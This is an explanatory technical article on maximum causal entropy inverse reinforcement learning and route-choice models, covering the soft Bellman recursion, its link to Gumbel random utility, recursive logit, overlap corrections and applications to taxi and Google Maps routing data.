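At the fork, ordinary conditioning lets the probability of each choice depend on the position of the barriers. Drivers who knew the position in advance would take the crossing 95% of the time with the barriers up and 0.1% of the time with them down. Causal conditioning requires a single probability for both cases, because the drivers learn the position only after they have chosen. Ziebart and his coauthors took causal conditioning from information theory, where researchers had used it to analyse communication channels with feedback.

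Causal entropy is the entropy of the causally conditioned distribution:

H(A ‖ S) = E[−ln P(A ‖ S)] = the sum over t of H(A_t | S₁, …, S_t, A₁, …, A_{t−1}).

Causal entropy is the sum of the uncertainty about each action, given only what the chooser knew at that moment. It is never smaller than the ordinary conditional entropy, because knowing the future cannot increase uncertainty about the past.

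Gleave and Toyer show what goes wrong if an analyst maximises the entropy of whole paths instead. That entropy is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the random transitions, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. For the crossing, the extra term is worth ln 2, or 0.69, which raises its value even if the model leaves the odds of the barriers alone. The three treatments compare as follows:

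| Treatment of the crossing | Value | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal entropy | −5 | 12% |
| Entropy of whole paths, with the true odds | −4.31 | 21% |
| Path model, with odds that can shift | −0.69 | 91% |

The principle of maximum causal entropy then selects, from all policies that reproduce the observed feature totals, the one with the highest causal entropy. The transition probabilities are fixed inputs. The journal version, *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013), describes the task as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. Here the driver is the unknown process and the barriers are the known one.

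### The soft Bellman recursion

Lagrange's method again attaches a weight to each feature constraint. Write r(s, a) for the resulting weighted sum, this time with reward weights, and π(a | s) for the policy. Apart from constants, the problem is to maximise

E[Σ r(s_t, a_t) − ln π(a_t | s_t)],

which is the expected reward plus the causal entropy.

The solution works backwards from the last step. In a given state s at that step, only one choice remains, so the task is to find the probabilities π(a) that maximise

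Σ π(a) [r(s, a) − ln π(a)]

and add up to one. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives r(s, a) − ln π(a) − 1 − ν = 0, where ν is the multiplier for the sum. The term r(s, a) − ln π(a) is therefore the same for every action, so π(a) is proportional to exp(r(s, a)). Because the probabilities add to one, the common term must equal ln Σ exp(r(s, a)), the soft maximum of the rewards. It is also the value V(s) of being in s at the last step.

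One step earlier, an action brings its own reward plus the value of whichever state follows. The chooser doesn't know which state that will be and has no influence over it beyond the choice of action, so the future enters as an average. The calculation is otherwise the same, with this total in place of r(s, a). Repeating it for every earlier step gives the soft Bellman recursion:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

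V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)), where the sum runs over actions

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

At the fork, the crossing has Q = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−10) = −5 and the detour has Q = −3. The probability of the crossing is e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻³), or 12%. The soft value of the fork is −2.87, slightly higher than the detour's −3, because the soft maximum adds a bonus for having a choice. Kang (2026) notes in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that this bonus is at most the logarithm of the number of actions.

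The causal recursion takes a soft maximum over actions but an ordinary average over outcomes. The path model's only error is that it softens the average too. When every action has a certain result, there is nothing to average, so the two recursions coincide and the path model's implications for road networks still hold. Replacing the soft maximum with the maximum turns the causal recursion into value iteration, the standard method for solving the Bellman equation. Scaling up the rewards has nearly the same effect. Doubling the penalty from 1 to 2 per minute lowers the share of drivers at the crossing from 12% to 2%.

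Fitting the weights takes the same backward and forward passes as before, except that the forward pass now splits the expected traffic according to the probability of each outcome as well as the policy. Ziebart and colleagues proved that the gradient is still the gap between observed and expected feature totals and that the search still converges to the most likely weights. If 12% of drivers take the crossing, the odds in favour of the detour are 88 to 12. These odds must equal exp(2θ), where θ is the penalty per minute, so θ is about 1.

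If later rewards are discounted, the recursion also has exactly one solution, even for tasks that never end. Kang's proof uses the fact that two soft maxima can't differ by more than the largest difference between their corresponding entries. With a discount factor of 0.9, each sweep therefore reduces the largest error by at least a tenth, whatever the starting values.

Maximum entropy's guarantee of the smallest worst-case log loss also holds for maximum causal entropy. Ziebart and colleagues proved this for a forecaster who knows the transition probabilities and predicts each action from what has happened so far. They noted that the path model lacks this guarantee. At the fork, the causal model fitted to the 88/12 data has an expected log loss of 0.37 per driver. The fitted path model has an expected log loss of 0.66, only slightly better than the 0.69 from always predicting fifty-fifty.

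The model assumes that people know the odds when they choose. If drivers think the barriers are down only 20% of the time, they will value the crossing at −2, and 73% of them will take it. An analyst who enters the true odds would then infer a penalty of −0.5 per minute, as if the drivers enjoyed waiting. The model also assumes that people judge a gamble by its average reward. If drivers particularly hate long waits, the analyst has to include a feature for long waits, such as whether the delay exceeds five minutes.

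### Three experiments with simulated choosers

In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal model on a helicopter, a pursuit game and a garage. They simulated all the data, so they knew the true rewards.

For the helicopter, they started from a controller that hovers optimally in a simulator with random disturbances. They added noise to its actions to produce five imperfect flights of 100 time steps each, then learned one cost function from these flights with the causal model and another with Ratliff and colleagues' maximum margin planning. They computed the optimal controller for each cost function and scored its flights under the true costs. The maximum-margin controller did badly because no cost function makes such noisy flights optimal. The controller from the causal model did at least as well as the demonstrations and often better.

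The improvement follows from the task's quadratic costs, which depend on squares and products of quantities such as the helicopter's position and speed. The causal model matches the averages of these squares and products, so its policy has the same true cost as the demonstrations. With quadratic costs, that policy is a steady control rule plus random noise. The optimal controller uses the same rule without the noise, which can only lower the cost. This argument depends on the quadratic form, so the result does not show that planning with learned costs will beat the demonstrator in other tasks.

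The pursuit game has three players who take turns moving on a four-by-four grid. Each attempted move succeeds with a probability between 0.2 and 1 that depends on the player. Each player also has a utility between −1 and 1 for sharing a square with each of the others, so one may chase a player who is trying to get away. Play continues after players meet. The experimenters drew these probabilities and utilities at random for six versions of the game and computed optimal policies for a range of planning horizons. To make the players inconsistent, they had each one follow a policy for a randomly chosen horizon. In some games, a fleeing player even helped its pursuer corner a third player whom the pursuer liked better.

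The models had to predict the actions in a sixth game from five games of 40 steps. The causal model consistently predicted better than the path model. Failed moves make this a hard test for the path model, which assumes a player can guarantee that a move succeeds by giving up some reward. If moves succeed one time in five, the player gives up ln 5, or about 1.6, units of reward for each success. The path model therefore treats a slow player as a quick one who receives less reward.

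When there are several players, each player's environment includes the other players, whose policies the analyst also doesn't know. Ziebart and colleagues estimated each player's policy in turn while holding the others fixed, and repeated the cycle. They acknowledged that this may not find the best solution. The inverse equilibrium approach of Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell avoids this problem by constraining the players' regret.

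In the third task, a mechanic faces a car that won't start. The mechanic can test a component to see whether it works, or replace it, and continues until the car runs. Each action has a cost to the owner, a profit for the mechanic and a time requirement, so the weights on these show whose interests the mechanic serves. Because the faults are hidden, the model conditions each action on the record of tests and repairs so far, and uses a known network of probabilities to predict the result of the next test.

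The experimenters added Gaussian noise to the expected value of each action, and the simulated mechanics chose the action with the highest resulting value. The comparison model ignored the mechanics' purposes and gave each action a probability proportional to how often it had occurred before. The causal model made fewer errors and gave higher probability to the actions the mechanics took, even with a tenth of the training data, and its error rate soon reached the minimum that the noise allowed. This is good evidence that building the structure of a task into a model reduces the data it needs. It is weaker evidence about real mechanics, because the simulated ones planned optimally apart from the noise, which is nearly what the model assumes.

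### A defence of the original path model

The path model for random outcomes began as a heuristic. Ziebart and colleagues already called their 2008 treatment approximate in *Human Behavior Modeling*, where they proposed maximising entropy relative to an "uncontrolled" distribution q, which weights each path by its transition probabilities alone.

Snoswell and colleagues later gave the 2008 formula a rigorous derivation from the same distribution. They looked for the distribution p over paths that matches the observed feature totals and is as close as possible to q, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

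D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(path) ln [p(path) / q(path)].

The solution is exactly the path model, with weights proportional to q(path) exp(reward(path)). In their view, the model therefore picks the behaviour that best agrees with the task's natural dynamics.

The path model stays as close as it can to the transition probabilities, but it can still violate them. If p comes from an actual policy, its transition probabilities cancel against those in q, and D(p ‖ q) is the negative of the causal entropy. Both models therefore minimise the same quantity, but the causal model allows only distributions that some policy can produce. The path model also allows others, including ones in which the barriers are nearly always up. Levine's repair of the path model adds the causal model's restriction by holding the transition probabilities fixed and adjusting only the policy, which leads to the soft Bellman recursion.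 *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents this as a way to avoid "optimism bias" and gives the example of the lottery, where buying a ticket looks like an excellent decision if we consider only people who have won.

Snoswell and colleagues tested their exact algorithm for the path model on FrozenLake, a small grid of ice on which a walker often slides in an unintended direction. They learned rewards from 50 demonstrations, planned with those rewards, and measured how much value the plans lost under the true rewards. The average loss was 55 with the exact algorithm, compared with 634 and 597 with two earlier algorithms for the path model. The comparison shows the benefit of computing the path model correctly, but it did not include the causal model and so does not show whether the path model is the right one to use.

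Luck still seems to have been a problem in the experiment. Even optimal walkers reached the goal in only about 82% of attempts, and the exact algorithm's loss never fell to zero, however many demonstrations it had. When the experimenters kept only the successful attempts, the loss vanished. One would expect this from a model that treats outcomes as partly chosen, since a fall through the ice would count as evidence of what the walker wanted.

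### Current usage

The causal formulation is standard in research from 2025 and 2026, and Gleave and Toyer had already called it the most popular in 2022. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) and Kang's lecture note both use the soft Bellman equation to link behaviour to rewards. Rawat and Rust build their survey around the same equation, partly because economists also derive it from random utility. In tasks without an end, total causal entropy can grow without limit, so researchers adjust the definition. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) discounts the entropy of later actions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which models very large populations of interacting choosers, uses the long-run average entropy per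 step.

"Maximum entropy" in a recent title usually means maximum causal entropy. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls its starting point "MaxEntIRL" and cites the 2008 paper, but its formula uses the entropy of the policy, as in the causal model. One exception is the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), which still teaches the path distribution with transition probabilities for random environments.

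Researchers also still use the path form for convenience, since it gives a path's relative probability directly from its total reward, while the causal model must first compute soft values for every state. Guided cost learning, a method for robots and other systems too complex for a table of states, takes advantage of this by estimating the partition function from a sample of paths. Gleave and Toyer warn that the method is well founded only when the result of each action is certain. When results are uncertain, it can learn a cost function that makes risky choices look better than they are.

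## What it means to call choices approximately optimal

In both the path model and the causal model, people choose better options more often than worse ones. In the two-route example, the fitted model predicts that 80% of drivers take the 10-minute route and 20% take the 12-minute one, but it does not explain why anyone takes the slower route. The literature offers three explanations, all consistent with the 80/20 split. They differ on whether the drivers on the slower route are making a mistake and on what those drivers will do when conditions change.

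### Why a driver might take the slower route

In the maximum-entropy explanation, the figure of 20% reflects the analyst's incomplete information, and the drivers could have any reason for what they do.

The random-utility explanation is that every driver picks the best route, but partly for reasons the analyst can't see, such as a child to drop off. John Rust extended the idea from single choices to sequences in a 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided when to replace engines. Zurcher might replace one engine and keep another with the same mileage because of something missing from the records. Economists call models of this kind dynamic discrete choice models.

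The remaining explanation is error. Drivers may misjudge the travel times, or not think it worth the effort to compare them. Rawat and Rust put Ramachandran and Amir's action-based model in this category. They also cite Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, who modeled people learning about their options when the effort required depends on how much the information reduces their uncertainty. If these people gather the best amount of information given that effort, their choices follow the same exponential formula. That result covers a single choice. For a sequence of choices, the model would also have to include what people learn along the way.

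### From hidden motives to the soft recursion

The random-utility explanation leads to the maximum-entropy formula if the hidden motives follow a particular distribution. Let option i have a measurable value vᵢ and an unseen part εᵢ, so that its total value is vᵢ + εᵢ. The standard assumption is that the unseen parts are independent of each other and follow the Gumbel distribution, also called the type I extreme-value distribution:

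P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)).

This is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Kang derives the choice probabilities from it. The best total value is at most x only if every option's total value is at most x, so the probabilities multiply:

P(best ≤ x) = the product over i of exp(−exp(vᵢ − x)) = exp(−S exp(−x)), where S = Σ exp(vᵢ).

The result is another Gumbel distribution, shifted by ln S. On average, then, the best option is worth ln S, the soft maximum of the measurable values. (There is also a constant of about 0.58, which disappears if the analyst shifts the unseen parts so that they average zero.)

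Option k is the best, with a total value of x, if its own total is x and all the others are lower. The probability density of this event is exp(vₖ) exp(−x) exp(−S exp(−x)). Adding it up over all x gives

P(choose k) = exp(vₖ) / S.

Economists call these logit probabilities. They have the same form as the probabilities that maximum entropy produces, although the derivation never mentions entropy.

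For sequences of choices, Rust assumed that the unseen parts of the rewards are drawn anew at every step, independent of the earlier ones. A person looking ahead doesn't know the next step's unseen parts, but knows that the best option there will be worth the soft maximum on average. The value of an action is therefore its immediate reward plus the average soft maximum of the states it may lead to, which is the soft Bellman recursion of the causal model.

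The converse also holds under some conditions. *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) uses a theorem of McFadden's to show that if people maximise total value, the unseen parts of that value are independent, and the choice probabilities have the logit form, then the unseen parts must follow the Gumbel distribution. Using the logit formula therefore means assuming a specific distribution for hidden motives. Rawat and Rust say that economists make this assumption largely for convenience, since other natural candidates, such as the normal distribution, give no simple formula. Assuming independence over time is also restrictive, because a driver who has a child to drop off today will probably have one tomorrow.

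### What closing a road would cost

Kang also proves a fact about the Gumbel distribution that matters for welfare. If people choose option k with probability P(k), the unseen part of k is worth −ln P(k) on average to those who choose it. People rarely choose an option that looks bad to the analyst unless they have a strong hidden reason. Averaged over everyone, the unseen part is worth −Σ P(k) ln P(k), the entropy of the choice. Rawat and Rust therefore interpret the entropy term in the causal model as the average reward that people receive but the analyst cannot see.

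Dividing these figures by the penalty of 0.69 per minute converts them into minutes. The hidden benefits are worth an average of 2.32 minutes to drivers on the 12-minute route and 0.32 minutes to drivers on the 10-minute route. After accounting for the slower route's extra 2 minutes, both groups are on average 0.32 minutes better off than they would be with a 10-minute drive that had no hidden benefits.

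If the city closes the 12-minute route, average travel time falls from 10.4 minutes to 10. If drivers had hidden reasons for their choices, the closure still leaves the fifth who used that route worse off by the equivalent of 1.6 minutes each, an average loss of 0.32 minutes across all drivers. If those drivers were simply making a mistake, the closure helps them by saving each 2 minutes. Maximum entropy alone can't determine whether the closure is an improvement, because it predicts what people do without modeling what they gain from it.

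The explanations also lead to different predictions if everyone gets a free app that shows each route's travel time. Drivers who already knew the times and had hidden reasons for their choices will carry on as before, while those who misjudged the times will switch to the faster route. The maximum-entropy forecast depends on the average travel time, which the app may change, so the analyst would have to collect new data.

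New roads can have different effects too. Without the 7-minute road from the bridge to the office, beside the 6-minute one, 80% of drivers go over the bridge. Whether the extra road raises that share depends on what drivers expect to do when they get there:

| What drivers expect at the bridge | Cost from the bridge onwards | Share going to the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| To take whichever road suits them that day | 5.4 minutes | 86% |
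| To take the faster road every time | 6 minutes | 80% |
| To take the slower road by mistake one time in three | 6.3 minutes | 76% |

The first row is the soft recursion, which counts every extra option as a benefit. This makes sense for people with hidden reasons, who may have a use for the slower road. The second row describes people who make errors but don't foresee them, as in the action-based model. The third row describes people who foresee their errors and would rather not have the extra road. An analyst who uses the soft recursion to plan roads is therefore relying on the random-utility explanation, or something close to it.

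### The equivalence result and its limits

In *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks*, Mai and Jaillet (2020) proved a general version of the link. They call two models equivalent if, after a fixed adjustment to the rewards, both produce the same values and the same optimal policy for any rewards. A Markov decision process with an entropy bonus and one with independent Gumbel shocks are equivalent in this sense. Stefano Ermon and colleagues showed this in 2015 for tasks with a fixed number of steps, and Mai and Jaillet extended it to tasks without an end. They point out that the economists' model therefore shares the causal model's guarantee on log loss.

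Other kinds of shock lead to other models. Mai and Jaillet give an example, with shocks that are not independent and identically distributed, that no entropy bonus can reproduce for all rewards. They also prove a broader equivalence between other bonuses and shocks whose distribution the analyst knows only in part. For instance, suppose the analyst knows only that each shock has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and assumes the distribution most favourable to the chooser. The matching bonus is then Σ σ√(π(1 − π)), where π is the probability of each action. Entropy is one of many possible bonuses, so choosing it means making an assumption about the hidden motives.

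Because of the equivalence, methods from one field work in the other. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller avoided solving the recursion again for every trial set of weights. As Rawat and Rust explain it, the analyst first estimates the choice probabilities directly from the data, then calculates the average total of each feature that would follow every action if people went on choosing with those probabilities. The hidden rewards along the way are also known, since they average −ln P. The value of an action is then a weighted sum of known totals plus a known correction, and finding the weights is no harder than for a single choice. However, sampling errors in the estimated probabilities carry over to the weights. In 2002 Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira addressed this by using the fitted model to update the probabilities and repeating the procedure. If the repetitions converge, they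 give the same estimate as the slower method of solving the recursion for every trial set of weights.

Economists and researchers in inverse reinforcement learning now accept the mathematics but disagree about what it means. Rawat and Rust describe the causal model as "nearly isomorphic" to the economists' model, but they see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. They say economists attribute apparent randomness to factors the analyst can't see, while researchers in inverse reinforcement learning treat it as a direct preference for mixing one's actions. Kang notes that no amount of data on states, actions and next states can distinguish these two explanations.

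Tran and colleagues put the warning more strongly: "Formal equivalence does not imply inferential equivalence." They say entropy may represent hidden variation in utility or limited precision, or may be only a mathematical device, and that each meaning has different implications for a change of policy. In their example, a driver who avoids a toll road may dislike the toll, have a school deadline to meet, lack access to a suitable vehicle or not know about the road. There may also be congestion, or a gap in the GPS record. A flexible reward function can fit the data equally well whichever of the six explanations is true, but only some of them imply that a lower toll would bring the driver back.

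### Recursive logit as a linear system

*A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set* (Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom, 2013) presents recursive logit, the transport researchers' version of the path model, as a sequence of road choices. At each junction, the driver learns a utility term for each outgoing road that the researcher cannot observe, then takes the road with the highest sum of immediate utility, that term and the expected value from there onwards.

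To see the calculation, take the original network and add a 2-minute connecting road between the bridge and the ring road, open in both directions. A road of m minutes again has weight 2⁻ᵐ. Write z for a place's partition function, the exponential of its value. Then

z(office) = 1

z(bridge) = 2⁻⁶ + 2⁻² z(ring road)

z(ring road) = 2⁻⁹ + 2⁻² z(bridge)

z(home) = 2⁻⁴ z(bridge) + 2⁻³ z(ring road).

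The values of z for the bridge and the ring road depend on each other, so the analyst solves the equations together and gets z(bridge) = 11/640, z(ring road) = 1/160 and z(home) = 19/10,240.

The same method works for any network on which the sum over paths is finite. Let M be a table with the weight of the road from k to a in row k and column a, and zero where there is no road. Let b be a list with 1 for the destination and 0 for every other place. In the notation of Oyama (2023), in *Global path preference and local response*, the equations become

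z = Mz + b, so z = (I − M)⁻¹b,

and a driver at k takes the road to a with probability M(k, a) z(a) / z(k). Fosgerau and colleagues let each state be the road that the driver is on rather than a place, so that turns can have costs too.

Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole path. Consider the drive from home to the ring road, across to the bridge and on to the office, which takes 3 + 2 + 6 = 11 minutes:

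[2⁻³ z(ring road) / z(home)] × [2⁻² z(bridge) / z(ring road)] × [2⁻⁶ / z(bridge)] = 2⁻¹¹ / z(home).

The product is 8/19 × 11/16 × 10/11 = 5/19, or 26%. The values of the places in between cancel, leaving the exponentiated reward of the path divided by the partition function at home, which is the path's probability under the maximum-entropy distribution. Fosgerau and colleagues describe their sequence of road choices as equivalent to a single logit choice among infinitely many paths. The number of paths is infinite because the driver could go back and forth between the bridge and the ring road any number of times.

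A driver who learns the unseen part of each road on reaching the junction thus has the same route probabilities as one who knows the unseen part of every complete route before leaving home, so an analyst can't tell from a record of routes which description is better. The analyst can, however, make a similar distinction for measured features. Oyama used a model that distinguishes between features that travellers take into account from anywhere on the network and features that they notice only at the junction, and applied it to GPS records of pedestrians. Greener streets attracted pedestrians who had already reached them, but pedestrians did not seem to plan their routes around greenery. If so, planting trees will bring few people to a street that they don't already pass.

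The calculation predates both interpretations. Dial's 1971 algorithm for assigning traffic to roads used local weights and two passes through the network, but allowed only routes that make steady progress. In 1996 Takashi Akamatsu removed that restriction by treating each trip as a Markov process, which allowed routes with loops and turned the problem into a system of linear equations. Dial and Akamatsu both solved the forward problem, with costs as inputs. Fosgerau and colleagues used the same kind of calculation in a search for the costs that best explain recorded trips, and applied it to a network with more than 7,000 roads.

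### Two routes that differ by one block

The shared formula has a well-known fault. Suppose three routes are equally good. One goes left from home, and the other two go right and follow the same roads except for a single block near the end. The model gives each route a third of the traffic, so it predicts that two thirds of drivers turn right. Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015) use a network of this kind in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis* and note that one would expect half the drivers to go each way, because the two right-hand routes are practically the same.

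In random-utility terms, the mistake is to treat the unseen parts of the routes' utilities as independent. A driver with a hidden reason to like one right-hand route almost certainly has the same reason to like the other, but the model draws the two unseen parts separately, which gives the right turn two chances of being best. In maximum-entropy terms, the model spreads probability over paths, so the result depends on which routes are counted as separate paths. If a mapmaker adds a traffic island that drivers can pass on either side, every route along that road becomes two paths and its weight doubles.

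Because of label bias, the action-based model happens to predict that half the drivers go each way here, but it would predict the same split if the two right-hand routes shared only their first block.

The fault also affects forecasts. The path model keeps the ratio between two routes' shares fixed whatever other routes are open, a property economists call independence from irrelevant alternatives. If roadworks close one of the right-hand routes, the model divides that route's drivers equally between the left-hand route and the remaining right-hand one, but nearly all of them would presumably go round the other side of the block.

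One way to correct this is to lower the utility of overlapping routes. Moshe Ben-Akiva and Michel Bierlaire's path-size correction, from 1999, divides the length of each road by the number of routes that use it, adds up the results along a route and divides by the route's total length. The result is the route's path size, and the analyst adds its logarithm to the route's utility. The left-hand route shares no roads, so its path size is 1 and its utility stays the same. If the right-hand routes share 95% of their length, each has a path size of 0.95/2 + 0.05 = 0.525. The model then predicts that 49% of drivers go left and 51% go right.

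The calculation requires a list of routes, which recursive logit was supposed to make unnecessary. Fosgerau and colleagues therefore proposed link size, a similar quantity for each road, based on the traffic the model predicts there under a preliminary set of weights. Link sizes add up along a path like any other feature, so the linear system still works. But the correction is specific to the network used to compute it. Unless the analyst recomputes it after the roadworks, the displaced drivers will again spread over the other routes in proportion to their existing shares.

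Nested recursive logit changes the unseen parts instead. Mai and colleagues give each road k its own noise scale μₖ, which sets how large the unseen parts are when a driver leaves that road. The value of being on k becomes

V(k) = μₖ ln Σ exp([v(a | k) + V(a)] / μₖ),

where v(a | k) is the measurable utility of continuing onto road a. A small scale at the last fork means that drivers have no strong hidden reasons to prefer one side of the block to the other, so having both adds little value. If the scale at home is 1, the share of drivers who turn right is 2^μ / (1 + 2^μ), where μ is the scale at the last fork. This is 67% for μ = 1, 59% for μ = 0.5 and 52% for μ = 0.1.

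The model also makes more plausible forecasts when a road closes. Mai and colleagues give an example with six routes in two groups of three, where each group shares its first road. When they remove the most popular route, the other two in its group gain 151% each and the three in the other group gain 93% each. Under plain recursive logit, all five would gain the same percentage.

This flexibility makes the model harder to compute. With different scales, the values along a path no longer cancel and the equations for z are no longer linear. Mai and colleagues solve them by repeated approximation. Starting from the plain model's solution instead of a cruder guess cut the number of rounds from about 200 to about 100. They can't estimate a separate scale for each of several thousand roads, so they let the scale depend on travel time, link size and the number of roads leading out.

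The tests used 1,832 car trips in the Swedish town of Borlänge, whose network has 3,077 junctions and 7,459 roads. Each model was fitted to 80% of the trips and used to predict the rest, in each of 40 random splits. Nested recursive logit had a lower log loss than plain recursive logit, and adding link size improved both. The most accurate model combined varying scales with link size, which suggests that neither correction alone fully accounts for overlap.

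Perturbed utility route choice, a newer approach that Tran and colleagues review, models the traffic on each road rather than individual paths. The predicted flows maximise total utility minus a penalty for concentrating traffic, subject to the condition that whatever enters a junction also leaves it. Overlapping routes share flow variables, so the model accounts for the overlap without a list of paths. But it gives less information about individual drivers, because different combinations of routes can produce the same flow on every road.

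## Costs learned from drivers' routes

The first large test of the maximum-entropy path model used data from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Ziebart and colleagues tracked 25 Yellow Cab drivers by GPS for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. GPS readings are sparse and noisy, so they used a particle filter to work out which roads each taxi took. The filter simulates many cars on the map and keeps those that best fit the readings. They split the routes at long stops into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy.

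They fitted the weights of their 22 features to 20% of the remaining trips and tested the model on the rest, 7,403 trips in all. Each model had to predict a route from its origin and destination:

| Model | Distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
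| Action-based model, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based model, cheapest path under its costs | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum-entropy path model | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The path model matched at least 90% of the distance on about 730 more trips than the fastest-route rule. But that rule was a weak baseline, since it estimated travel times from each road's speed category and ignored turns and traffic. The action-based model, which also learned costs from drivers' routes, achieved more than four fifths of the path model's improvement in distance matched. The path model matched one percentage point more of the distance than the action-based model and reached a 90% match on about 165 more trips. Ziebart and colleagues found the path model's advantage statistically significant on every measure, but it still matched less than 90% of the distance on nearly half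 the trips.

The gain in probability is larger. The path model typically gave the recorded route a probability of about 1 in 940, compared with 1 in 2,700 for the action-based model. Both figures are small because a trip across a city has many slightly different variants. Ziebart and colleagues do not say whether they computed the test probabilities over all paths or only within the restricted class they used for training. If they used the restricted class, the path model had fewer paths to spread its probability over, which may have inflated its figure.

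A restricted class also rules out some routes. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* considers learning to choose among the five or so routes that Google Maps returns for a trip, but rejects the idea because the route people drove was often not among them.

The fitted weights have no natural unit, so Ziebart and colleagues converted them to seconds by assuming that drivers travel at 65 miles per hour on interstates, so a mile takes about 55 seconds. This gave them a cost in seconds for each kind of turn and for a mile of each type of road. They also learned a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, so a route with 100 segments costs 56 seconds more than an otherwise identical route with 60 segments.

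These costs combine travel time with taste, because travel time is not one of the 22 features. A high cost for a road type may mean that drivers dislike it or only that it is slow. Every mile also counts three times, under its road type, its speed category and its number of lanes. Adding ten seconds a mile to the cost of every road type and subtracting ten from that of every speed category would leave the cost of every route unchanged, so how much of a road's cost is due to its type can't be determined from the trips.

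### Predicting turns and destinations

Because the path model gives a probability for every path, it can also predict how a trip in progress will continue. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used the same taxi records to predict a driver's next turn, whole route and destination.

They first surveyed 21 students to see how much drivers differ, asking them to choose among seven routes between two familiar places under six conditions, such as rush hour and after snow. No route got more than eight votes under any condition, and only six students chose the same route every time. The researchers therefore added features for the time of day, the day of the week, and reports of accidents, congestion and closures, which they collected every 15 minutes. They also gave each road segment its own weight to capture qualities missing from the map, and penalized large weights to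 prevent overfitting. This time they trained on 80% of the trips.

The first task was to predict 55,725 decisions at junctions, given the destination. Random guesses were right 46.4% of the time. A model that copied the most common past choice, given the roads just travelled, was right 86.2% of the time. The path model reached 91.0% without the context features and 93.2% with them.

Giving the copying model the destination instead of the recent roads did not help. With the map divided into four million destination cells, its accuracy fell to 59.3%, because most combinations of junction and destination had few or no examples. The path model avoids this problem because the same costs apply to every destination.

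On whole routes, the path model matched 82.6% of the distance, and it matched at least 90% of the distance on 61.0% of trips. The corresponding figures were 72.5% and 44.0% for the fastest-route rule, and 62.5% and 30.1% for the copying model. The path model did better here than in the first study, but the researchers had changed both the features and the amount of training data, so it is unclear which change helped most.

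To infer an unknown destination, Ziebart and colleagues used Bayes' rule, which combines how common each destination is with how well it explains the route so far. Suppose a driver has gone from A to B. Among drivers bound for destination d, the share who begin this way is

exp(−cost so far) × Z(B→d) / Z(A→d),

where Z(B→d) is the partition function over all paths from B to d. The cost so far is the same for every destination, so it cancels and leaves

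P(d | path so far) ∝ P(d) × Z(B→d) / Z(A→d).

In the original two-route example, 80% of drivers going to the office take the bridge. Suppose other drivers leave the same home for an airport that is 17 minutes away by the bridge and 13 by the ring road. At a penalty of ln 2 per minute, the odds against the bridge are 16 to 1, so about 6% of airport drivers take it. If the two destinations are equally common, a driver on the bridge is going to the office with probability 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.06), or 93%. If airport trips are four times as common as office trips, the probability falls to 77%.

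The researchers tested the method on 1,881 held-out trips. They compared it with the copying model and with Predestination, a system by John Krumm and Eric Horvitz that assumes people take efficient routes to wherever they are going. The table gives the average error in kilometres, using the best variant of each method at each point:

| Share of trip observed | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
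|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Predestination | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Path model | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The path model's advantage over Predestination is clearest early in the trip and disappears between 60% and 80% of the way through. Predicting the probability-weighted average of the possible destinations, rather than the single most probable one, also reduces error early on. After 10% of the trip, it lowered the mean error from 11.2 kilometres to 6.7.

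### Google Maps

In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still described Google's route-planning work as the largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning they knew of. The Google team fitted costs to 110 million trips on a network of about 200 million states. Barnes (2023) reported in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* a relative improvement of 16 to 24% in the share of trips that exactly match the suggested route.

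To make the problem manageable, the team divided the world into regions and learned a separate cost function for each. It also merged road segments where drivers had no choice of turn, and started the backward pass from shortest-path values, which are closer to the final answer than the usual starting point. The team's hybrid algorithm, which runs ten steps of the soft recursion before the shortest-path search, trained 70% faster than the full path model. The final worldwide model still took 1.4 years of GPU time, spread over a large cluster.

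The system stores the learned cost of every segment and answers route requests by searching for the path with the lowest total cost, which is also the most probable under the path model.

The team compared its model with the fastest route by predicted travel time, and with a version that added hand-tuned penalties for undesirable features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. It tested several kinds of reward in nine metropolitan areas before training the worldwide model. The table gives the share of trips that each method predicted exactly, using the hybrid algorithm for all the learned rewards:

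| Costs | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Separate adjustment for each road segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network plus segment adjustments | 50.3% | 55.6% |

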